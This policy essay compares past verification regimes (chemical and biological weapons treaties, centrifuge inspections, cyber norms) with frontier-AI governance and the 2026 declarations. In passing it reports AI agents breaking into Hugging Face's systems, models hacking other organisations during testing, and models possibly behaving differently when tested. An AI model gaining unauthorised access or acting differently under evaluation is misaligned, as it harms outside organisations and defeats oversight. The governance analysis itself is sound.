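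The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans weapons whose ingredients often have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Checking compliance therefore requires sending foreign inspectors into commercial plants, so one might have expected chemical companies to oppose the convention.

Chemical companies took part in the talks on banning chemical weapons. The main American, European and Japanese trade associations advised negotiators during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. In 1989, officials and executives from many countries met in Canberra to discuss how a ban could work. The American association later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. It was concerned about the industry's reputation and also its sales, since the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with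 countries that have not joined.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare each year the plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. Schedule 1 of the treaty lists chemicals with little use except as weapons, Schedule 2 lists ingredients with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk. Governments also declare plants that make other organic chemicals and might be converted to make weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check a selection of sites. According to guidance for British firms from DESNZ, the energy department, these visits are meant to build confidence and act as a deterrent.

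How often inspectors visit depends on the danger. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) gives the OPCW's inspection plans for 2000, when inspections of the fourth group were just starting.

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections planned for 2000 | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 35 | 25 | about 70% |
| Schedule 2 | 178 | 67 | 38% |
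| Schedule 3 | 429 | 34 | 8% |
| Other organic chemicals | about 5,500 | 6 | 0.1% |

If inspectors had chosen plants at random each year, a Schedule 3 plant would have had a 34% chance of at least one visit in five years (1 − 0.92⁵), and a plant in the last group would have had about a 0.5% chance. The OPCW later carried out many more inspections in that group.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a separate annex on confidentiality. Inspectors may ask only for what they need, and staff see a confidential document only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after their employment ends. If someone leaks, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can discipline them and, in a serious case, lift their immunity from prosecution. A commission considers breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.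 The OPCW accepts no liability, so a company could not recover its losses from it if a trade secret leaked. National officials give plants some further protection. India's National Authority CWC, for example, requires escort officers to protect a plant's confidential information during a visit.

Negotiators had more trouble with challenge inspections, in which one state accuses another and inspectors go to the suspected site, declared or not. The site might be a weapons laboratory with secrets that have nothing to do with chemicals. Britain tried out a solution in practice inspections of its own military sites, and it went into the treaty as "managed access". In managed access, inspectors check one agreed fact while the host covers other secrets. OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the published treaty text, allows the host to:

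- remove sensitive papers and log off computers;
- put shrouds over equipment, stores and displays;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
- use "random selective access", in which inspectors pick a given number or percentage of buildings and enter only those;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

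The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it covered does not violate the agreement. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

Suppose a site has 40 buildings and inspectors with random selective access may enter ten. If one building holds evidence of a violation, they have a 25% chance of entering it. If three do, the chance of entering at least one rises to about 59%. The host keeps 30 buildings closed, but it can't know in advance which ones, so it would have to remove any evidence from all 40 to be sure of hiding a violation.

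Hosts can also abuse these rights. After a challenge inspection team lands, the treaty gives the host up to 108 hours before it must let the team inside the perimeter. A host could use that time to move some things, though perhaps not to remove chemical residue from pipes and drains.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The OPCW's governing council can block a request only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours, so the risk of being blocked doesn't explain why no state has tried. States probably fear that inspectors will find nothing and clear a guilty state, or that the accused state will request an inspection in return. They have preferred less confrontational procedures. After Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and the organisation confirmed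 which chemical it was. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes the network of laboratories that support such findings and must keep passing proficiency tests to remain members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked much better on declared weapons than on hidden ones. By July 2023, members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But the OPCW had certified Russia's declared stockpile as destroyed in September 2017, a little over five months before the Salisbury nerve agent attack. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons.

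### Biological weapons: the inspections that never began

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme for two decades, partly behind a civilian pharmaceutical agency. In 1995, governments began negotiating a protocol that would add declarations and visits. The United States rejected both the protocol and its whole approach in July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley explained why in a speech, published as USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001).

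Mahley argued that the negotiators had copied the chemical treaty without noticing what made it work. Chemical precursors are toxic and corrosive, and the economics of making them favour a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of that kind would be suspicious for that reason alone. But almost any sizeable biological facility could turn to weapons work. The United States estimated that it had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities and that the list kept changing. The protocol would have covered an almost arbitrary selection of such facilities, with visits to a random sample of that selection, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

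He also thought the business secrets were of a different kind. A plant's overall capacity reveals its market and likely profit, and a routine arrangement of equipment may give the firm its advantage. Visitors might infer such things from what they happened to see. A firm that hid everything sensitive could look guilty, and a competitor or hostile government could then make an accusation that the firm could refute only by revealing more. For American biodefence, which studies pathogens to protect against them, he considered full declarations an unacceptable risk and partial ones too easy to evade.

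Pearson and two British colleagues answered Mahley point by point. Between 1996 and 2000, governments had reported on eleven practice visits, including two at biodefence facilities, and found minimal risk to secrets. No country would receive more than seven randomly selected visits a year, each by at most four people for at most two days. By comparison, the US Food and Drug Administration was making about 22,000 inspections a year. They also noted that Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that chemical inspections had so far not cost the United States sensitive security or commercial information, and that he was confident biological work could be protected equally well. They added that the United States complained of incomplete declarations after successfully arguing that fewer facilities should be declared.

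Pearson and colleagues make the stronger argument about business secrets. Their evidence isn't conclusive, because governments arranged the practice visits and a hostile team might have learned more. But the United States cited no case in which a visit had exposed a secret.

Mahley's other objection, that visits would not catch anyone, is harder to answer. Pearson and colleagues reply that the visits were meant to make declarations more reliable and build confidence, not to catch cheats, and that a cheat could still never be certain of escaping notice. The protocol would probably have improved on a treaty with no visits at all, but it probably would not have exposed a second Soviet programme.

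Biodefence may have mattered more than the speech suggests. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but visits or fuller declarations could have drawn attention to it.

The United States was not the only obstacle. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, recorded that some fifty countries, nearly all of those taking part, supported continuing them. But it also recorded suspicions that some delegations had rushed to endorse the text to score points before an expected American refusal. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway. Dando and Whitby (2025) note that in 2010 Mahley again listed the use of the chemical treaty as a model among the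 American concerns. The convention still has no inspectors a quarter of a century after the rejection.

### Centrifuge plants: entry at two hours' notice

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate the lighter atoms, which sustain a chain reaction, from the heavier ones. One machine separates only a little, so a plant connects many into cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can make bomb material if its owner reconnects the cascades and runs the uranium through repeatedly. The IAEA needed to know that nobody was doing this, but the operators did not want visitors near the machines, because someone who understood the design might help another country build them.

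The dispute became acute at Almelo, in the Netherlands, where Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium together. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the enrichment hall and were refused. They could weigh what went in and out, but from outside the hall they couldn't assure anyone that the plant wasn't enriching to higher levels.

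In November 1980, the three partners joined the United States, Japan, Australia and the inspectorates of the IAEA and the European Communities in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. All six governments had centrifuge technology to protect. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that after two and a half years they chose "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls.

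An Idaho National Laboratory guide for plant designers describes how inspectors check the cascade halls of uranium enrichment plants. They ask to enter the hall between 4 and 14 times a year, at times the operator can't predict, and typically get in within two hours. Inside, they look for new equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, and for changes in the pipes that connect the cascades. They can also hold a detector against a pipe to check how enriched the gas is. They compare what they see with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities, so neither can open it alone.

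The agreement could work because most of the evidence of misuse was in the pipes, so inspectors did not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal details of the centrifuges, where the valuable secrets were.

The two-hour limit matters because reconnecting a cascade and then undoing the change both take time. The aim is to detect within a month 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a bomb. Outside the cascade halls, where there is less to hide, inspectors visit monthly or at short notice to weigh cylinders and take samples.

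Operators still generally don't allow cameras in the cascade halls, and inspectors seldom get samples of gas from inside, although the rules provide for them. Inspectors can instead wipe surfaces for traces of uranium, a method that has helped to reveal enrichment above the declared level since 1996. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that the original approach had weaknesses, and that some plants could make a bomb's worth of material faster than the designers of that approach had assumed. Where wider inspection powers apply, operators may also restrict access under a procedure called managed access, but they must declare in advance what they are restricting and why. If they hide too much for inspectors to reach a conclusion, the case can go to the agency's governing board.

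Even allies found this bargain hard to reach. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used government records to show that the three partners at Almelo spent the first year arguing over a common position. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors. The wider group also disagreed about whether safeguards should look for undeclared activity. The United States thought they should, while West Germany and Japan did not. The group agreed on what inspectors would do in the hall without settling that question.

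The project protected the technology from inspectors, but the technology had already leaked. In the 1970s A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, stole centrifuge designs. Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* recounts how his network later supplied know-how to Iran. Inspections at declared plants also could not find undeclared ones. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the site at Fordow became public in 2009, after Western intelligence services had found it.

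### Cyber operations: eleven norms and no inspectors

States have never tried to inspect one another's cyber weapons. A software flaw that an intelligence service plans to exploit stops being useful soon after the software's maker learns of it, so showing it to an inspector could make it useless. States have instead tried to agree on what they should do with capabilities that remain secret.

In 2015, a United Nations group of experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The General Assembly endorsed them that December, and all member states reaffirmed them in 2021. Three are restraints. A state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, harm its computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful attacks. The other eight cover:

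- helping a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack;
- protecting one's own infrastructure;
- keeping supply chains secure;
- reporting software flaws responsibly;
- exchanging information to fight criminal and terrorist use;
- respecting human rights online;
- weighing all the relevant evidence before blaming anyone;
- cooperating on stability and security in general.

In mid-December 2015, while the UN General Assembly was finishing its session, hackers were already inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies. On 23 December they cut power to about 225,000 customers. In 2020, American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack and over the 2017 NotPetya malware, which spread from Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide. Russia denies responsibility. More recently, the United States has accused China of planting access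 in American infrastructure for use in a future conflict, which China also denies. Planting access may not break the norm, because the norm concerns damage.

The public record is bound to look bad because it leaves out attacks that governments decided against. It does show that some states attacked infrastructure even after endorsing the norms. No official body judges who has complied.

Victims and their allies enforce the norms mainly by public attribution, or naming the state they hold responsible. In February 2018, the United States, Britain and several other governments blamed Russia for NotPetya within days of one another. They had to persuade the world without revealing how they knew, which is the disclosure dilemma Carnegie and Carson describe. No neutral body checks the evidence, so a government that already distrusts the accusers can dismiss what they say.

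Publicly attributing a violation may also weaken the norm it is meant to defend. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson use nuclear cases to argue that publicising violations reveals how common they are and makes other states feel more threatened by them. They find that enforcers who understand this publicise selectively. Governments may stay silent about cyber operations for the same reason, though this is hard to distinguish from silence meant to protect their sources.

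| Case | What was secret | Who held it | What outsiders could observe | Who inspected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Industrial processes; military sites | Companies and armed forces | Plants, stockpiles, chemical residue | OPCW | Members destroyed declared stockpiles; some states kept or used undeclared weapons |
| Biological weapons | Production methods; biodefence work | Companies, laboratories and governments | Buildings, but little that distinguishes weapons work | Nobody | The protocol failed in 2001 |
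| Centrifuge plants | Machine design | Six governments and their operators | Pipes, uranium flows, traces on surfaces | IAEA and the European inspectorate | Inspectors entered declared plants; designs leaked by other routes |
| Cyber operations | Software flaws, tools and intelligence sources | Intelligence services and armed forces | Damage to victims | Nobody; victims and allies investigate | Wide endorsement, repeated attacks and disputed blame |

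### How much of this carries over to frontier AI?

The two cases with working inspections both relied on physical traces. A chemical plant leaves residue in its drains, and a centrifuge that has made bomb-grade uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth. Training a frontier model takes so much electricity and so many specialised chips that it is hard to hide. But a large data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running a model that its owner promised not to use. AI resembles biology in this respect, because biological facilities were visible but forbidden work in them looked like permitted work.

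Inspectors inside the building might still use something like managed access. An evaluator could learn whether a model passes an agreed danger threshold without seeing its training code, much as a sample analysis can be limited to showing whether a listed chemical is present. Random selective access might let an evaluator choose which internal uses of a model to examine. But AI has no agreed equivalent yet of the cascade pipes, where inspectors could detect misuse without learning the design. Test results are the obvious candidate, but the developer usually produces them, and a model may behave differently when it is tested.

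The pace of change is a greater difficulty. After more than a decade of deadlock, the Hexapartite group took two and a half years to agree on inspecting machines that were already running. The biological talks lasted more than six years before they failed. The chemical treaty's lists went unchanged until 2019, when members added Novichok agents more than a year after the Salisbury poisonings. Before then, if a host had limited the analysis to listed chemicals, an inspector could have sampled a Novichok and reported nothing. A list of dangerous AI capabilities could become outdated much sooner, so an agreement would need to give someone the authority to revise the list without renegotiating the whole treaty.

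Frontier AI has the advantage of involving few organisations. Mahley's strongest argument against the biological protocol was that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands. The leading AI developers are few enough to negotiate together, as the centrifuge powers did, and for inspectors to visit every one instead of choosing at random among thousands of plants. But the Hexapartite group included no commercial rivals of uncertain loyalty, and its six governments were on friendly terms, whereas the main AI developers belong to two competing powers. The number of organisations with a given capability will also rise quickly if open-weight models continue to catch up within months.

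AI looks most like cyber weapons in how easily it can be copied. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an attack tool that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, the WannaCry ransomware, which the US government later blamed on North Korea, used it to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals. Pakistan needed years of engineering to turn stolen centrifuge drawings into a working plant, but someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and could run it almost at once, given enough computing power.

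This gives developers a better reason to keep inspectors away from the weights than chemical companies had for hiding their equipment. But inspectors aren't necessarily the main danger. Khan worked for a contractor, and the unauthorised users who reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly used a contractor's access.

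## What have governments and AI companies agreed so far?

Since 2023, governments and companies have issued joint declarations and voluntary commitments on frontier AI. Frontier AI has no counterpart to the chemical weapons treaty or the centrifuge agreement.

### From Hiroshima to New Delhi

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October it published a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Under the code, developers should have independent outsiders test their systems, report publicly on what the systems can and can't do, and work towards sharing information about incidents. In April 2026, the Japanese and French leaders reaffirmed the process as a basis for international governance, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

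A few days after the code appeared, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They also encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, but didn't say who would judge what was appropriate.

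Companies made more specific promises in Seoul in May 2024, when sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Each also promised to be open about how it carried this out, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company would judge this for itself. It would share what it could not publish with trusted bodies such as its home government, "as appropriate".

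The next big summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on safety. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain, signed a statement on open and ethical AI. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "excessive regulation", while Britain cited its national interest. ThePrint, an Indian news site, relayed reports that the British government thought the statement did not go far enough on global governance and national security, so the two governments may have refused for nearly opposite reasons. The other signatories listed in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* are mainly international organisations, research institutes and campaign groups. They include Hugging Face but no frontier developer.

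India held the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and its officials expected a quarter of a million visitors. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), written as the summit opened, predicted that the summit would probably not produce any meaningful governance agreement, partly because it was too crowded. The signatories of the November 2026 declaration left New Delhi out of their list of the efforts they were building on. This only weakly supports the prediction, since they left out Bletchley too.

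### From Evian to the White House

When G7 leaders met in Evian, France, in June 2026, they had a working lunch with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI. SecurityWeek reported that a US government directive had just forced Anthropic to take its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, and that the dispute had increased European distrust of American dominance in AI. The lunch seems to have produced contacts more than commitments, and President Emmanuel Macron used those contacts again in November.

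In early August, the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration kept its rules private and that smaller American developers objected. Foreign governments and others who haven't seen the rules can't copy them or criticise a company for breaking them.

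The first international text of the autumn was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or foreign ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. When it was published, the list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or any company. Other leaders could still add their names.

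The signatories asked companies to write transparent safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". "Mandatory" has little force there, because a company can change its own protocol. "Pre-deployment" is also unclear when a developer first uses a model internally, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The request that evaluators get "sufficient access to assess risks" is better worded, because it bases how much a company should reveal on what evaluators need to do their work. An evaluator who got too little access could say so publicly.

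The signatories wanted governments to develop shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The developer would normally be the first to know that a model had crossed a threshold, but the signatories did not explicitly ask anyone to report it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted that they did not call for a slowdown, although several heads of AI companies had done so days earlier.

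On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. Altman and Amodei briefed it, according to the Associated Press. The United States, China, Britain and France, four of the main absentees from the Call for Control, took part as permanent members. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the signatories of the November declaration cited only a "meeting".

President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They stated that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Microsoft did not sign it. No foreign government is a party to it, so none gained a right to see an auditor's findings or to be told about an incident.

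Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said it had "a tremendous self-policing aspect". Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* is by a former negotiator for CFIUS, the American committee that screens foreign investment for security risks. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. A CFIUS lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", the verbs in the accord's main sentence, because nobody could show that a signatory had broken them. "Will" appears only at the end, where the companies promise that they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. Both authors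 agree that it is voluntary. If the companies write common standards at their meetings and publish them, outsiders will have something specific to judge them by.

### Who signed in Paris?

Macron held another meeting on 9 November, partly by video. The French presidency said about fifty people took part, including executives from seven AI companies, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. The US Treasury secretary attended, although the United States did not sign the resulting declaration. His attendance suggests that the US government was willing to hear what its companies were promising abroad.

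Official lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Early press reports, such as one in the Canadian technology publication BetaKit, used that figure. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the French account, the leaders who took part in the meeting came from the same nine states. The Dutch list is probably more current, since the Canadian page describes its own as "being updated" and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also counts Japan among the first endorsers.

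Nine companies are on both lists: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, before both companies signed. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese developer Sakana AI and four civil society organisations, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio leads. Google, Meta and xAI are on neither list, though all three had signed at Seoul and at the White House. No Chinese company is on either list.

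The published texts also differ slightly. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version, which seems to have gone online about an hour before the French one, omits "and verification". Someone may have added the words late, or Ottawa may have published an earlier draft. The difference matters little in practice, because none of the three commitments that follow uses the word.

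| 2026 text | Who signed | Notable absentees | How anyone would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders or ministers of 20 countries; the European Commission | US, China, UK, France, Japan; all companies | Signatories ask UN members to explore an institution that could enable verification |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Every other government; Microsoft | Company controls and outside audits, without legal force |
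| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments on the Dutch list; nine or ten companies | US, China; Google, Meta, xAI | National authorities, where they have standards; no penalties or timetable |

### What the Paris qualifiers leave to the developer

The developers in Paris committed to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". This is one of the stronger promises in the declaration, but the signatories set no date for disclosure and did not say whether the promise covers unreleased models. It also covers only known risks, which leaves out any that a developer never looked for. Pachocki has admitted that OpenAI's testing may have such gaps.

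The promise on testing has more conditions. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Deciding what evaluation is proportionate requires an estimate of the risk, and only the developer can make one for an unreleased model. A developer that wrongly believes its model is harmless could therefore refuse evaluators in good faith. The words about existing practices would also let a company keep the promise without changing what it does.

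Governments and companies also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. Global News thought this could cut through the cryptic warnings that AI companies often give about their own models. A common format would help outsiders compare developers, and it would reveal some gaps if every company had to fill in the same headings. But the signatories did not define "non-sensitive", and wrote only that the repository "could" contain material such as red-teaming protocols (instructions for attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and stress test results. Whoever ran an evaluation, usually the developer, will decide what to leave out.

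Some of these exceptions are reasonable, such as those for the details of bioweapons tests. But under managed access at a chemical site, a host that covers something must still try to show by other means that it is following the rules. The Paris signatories accepted no such duty, so a developer that withholds a finding as sensitive does not have to explain why, show the finding to a confidential reader or even mention that it exists.

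| Promise | Limiting words | Who decides what they mean |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and risks | "known" | The developer, which chooses how hard to look |
| Support independent evaluation | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | The developer |
| Publish evaluation findings | "non-sensitive" | Whoever ran the evaluation |
| Comply with safety standards | "established or recognized by competent national authorities" | Governments, chiefly the home government |
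| Be able to shut models down | "within their control" | Partly a matter of fact, but outsiders can't check it |
| Share news of serious incidents | "recognize the value of" | The developer, which usually learns of them first |

Two of the promises leave less to the developer's discretion. The signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, throughout a model's life and with independent evaluation. This is the firmest language in the declaration, but it depends on such standards existing. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, did not sign, and it had few binding rules for frontier developers.

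Developers also promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, "including during training and internal use". This is the declaration's only explicit mention of internal use, and it gives foreign governments a public commitment about a stage they can't see. The companies did not say when they would use the shutdown mechanism, and they did not offer to demonstrate it. The promise covers only models "within their control", so it excludes copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

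The provisions on incident reporting are weaker. All the signatories say they are "committed" to information sharing and early warning, but the detailed wording is much softer. They "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents, and sharing timely news of serious incidents and warning signs. They also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They don't say who should receive reports, and they set no deadlines for "timely" sharing, unlike California's law.

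The governments made one fairly firm promise of their own, to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks. Unlike the declaration's other sources of information, an employee can raise concerns without the company first deciding that disclosure is appropriate. But the Finnish or Dutch government can do little to protect someone who works in San Francisco from being fired.

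Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that the French communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions. It also reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a leading subject of his country's G20 presidency in 2027, which would bring the matter to a group that includes both the United States and China.

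### Did it take a crisis?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in March that rapid progress on global rules might become possible only after a crisis. They see the obstacle as countries' interests, which better summits and clearer principles can't change. The United States sees no reason to limit its industry by international agreement when it could regulate at home. China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Smaller powers are reluctant to be strict because they worry about losing access to the technology.

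A crisis would make inaction worse for governments than coordination. Leaders would have less time to decide, and those who usually block agreement would find it harder to do so. Wilkinson and colleagues point to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter capital requirements for banks. But they also warn that the response to a crisis can be disjointed, as it was with COVID-19, and they expect rules that governments improvise after a disaster to be bad. They want states to draft treaties in advance, agree on red lines and give testing institutes a formal role in emergencies.

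The sequence of events in 2026 partly supports them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing. In early September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. The Call for Control, the Security Council meeting, the White House accord and the Paris Declaration followed in the seven weeks from 21 September. The Call's signatories gave the incidents as a reason, writing that they had recently seen AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems".

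But other things were happening at the same time. World leaders gather at the General Assembly every September, Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, that week, and Macron was following up on a G7 meeting held before the July attack. The dates alone don't establish how much each of these mattered. Governments had also reached agreements without a crisis, including the Hiroshima code, the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul commitments. The six centrifuge powers likewise accepted inspectors without an accident prompting them.

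Wilkinson and colleagues could answer that their argument is about binding rules and that the AI texts from before 2026 were voluntary, but so were the texts that followed the incidents. Five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a treaty requiring them to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation might cross borders. Nearly four months after the Hugging Face attack, the signatories in Paris recognised the value of sharing news of serious incidents. The response may have been weaker because the attack was far less terrible than Chernobyl, but that explanation makes the theory hard to test, because any weak agreement can be explained by saying the crisis was too small.

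Chatham House also makes a more modest argument that fits 2026 better, which is that crises tend to lead governments to use existing mechanisms instead of creating new ones. The Paris signatories built on "existing frameworks", "existing reporting arrangements" and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes. Governments already had a set of voluntary promises in 2026, and they repeated them.

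### Old promises and new signatures

Critics find the repetition discouraging. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the Paris text, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work. Because it hasn't worked before." The former CFIUS negotiator thought the White House accord was similar in spirit to the promises companies made to the Biden administration in 2023, but less detailed. Wilkinson and colleagues had already warned that non-binding codes risk recording the existing situation without changing it.

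The texts largely support the critics. The Hiroshima code already included public reporting of capabilities, independent testing and the sharing of incident information three years before Paris. The limits on disclosure have also changed little, from "context-appropriate" at Bletchley to "as appropriate" in Paris. In one respect the companies promised less in November 2026 than in May 2024. In Seoul they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a set level, while in Paris they promised to be able to turn a model off. The Seoul commitments may still stand, since the Paris signatories cite them, but nobody restated the promise not to develop or deploy such a model.

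Repeating a norm can help people come to take it for granted, but repeating a vague promise mostly gets them used to the vague wording. "As appropriate" would be more useful if a later text listed what a developer may withhold, or named someone other than the developer to rule on disputed cases.

The signatories have changed more than the wording. The American and Chinese governments both signed at Bletchley, but neither signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed alongside heads of government. The French presidency presented this as the first time that companies had made such commitments towards a coordinated international response, which seems overstated because sixteen companies had already signed commitments at Seoul. Still, a small state that can't regulate an American developer can now quote the developer's own promise back to it, as campaigners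 did with the commitments the Soviet Union signed at Helsinki.

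## Have companies kept their promises?

No one can hold a developer to its promises without knowing whether it kept them. Several groups have tried to find out, mostly by collecting and scoring what companies publish.

### The marks so far

Companies made the earliest large set of promises to the Biden White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed. They broke eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and gave a point for each item that the company's own public documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers scored every item independently, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

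On evidence up to the end of 2024, the average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. These scores don't show that the promises changed any company's behaviour. The first companies to sign scored higher than later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business already fitted the commitments better. The scores are also out of date, because companies have since replaced their main models and several have published fuller safety documents.

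Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024, among other things, to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises. Four more companies joined later. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight of the twenty without a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named only six. The two sources seem to differ over IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices. Whether those two kept the promise depends on what counts as a framework.

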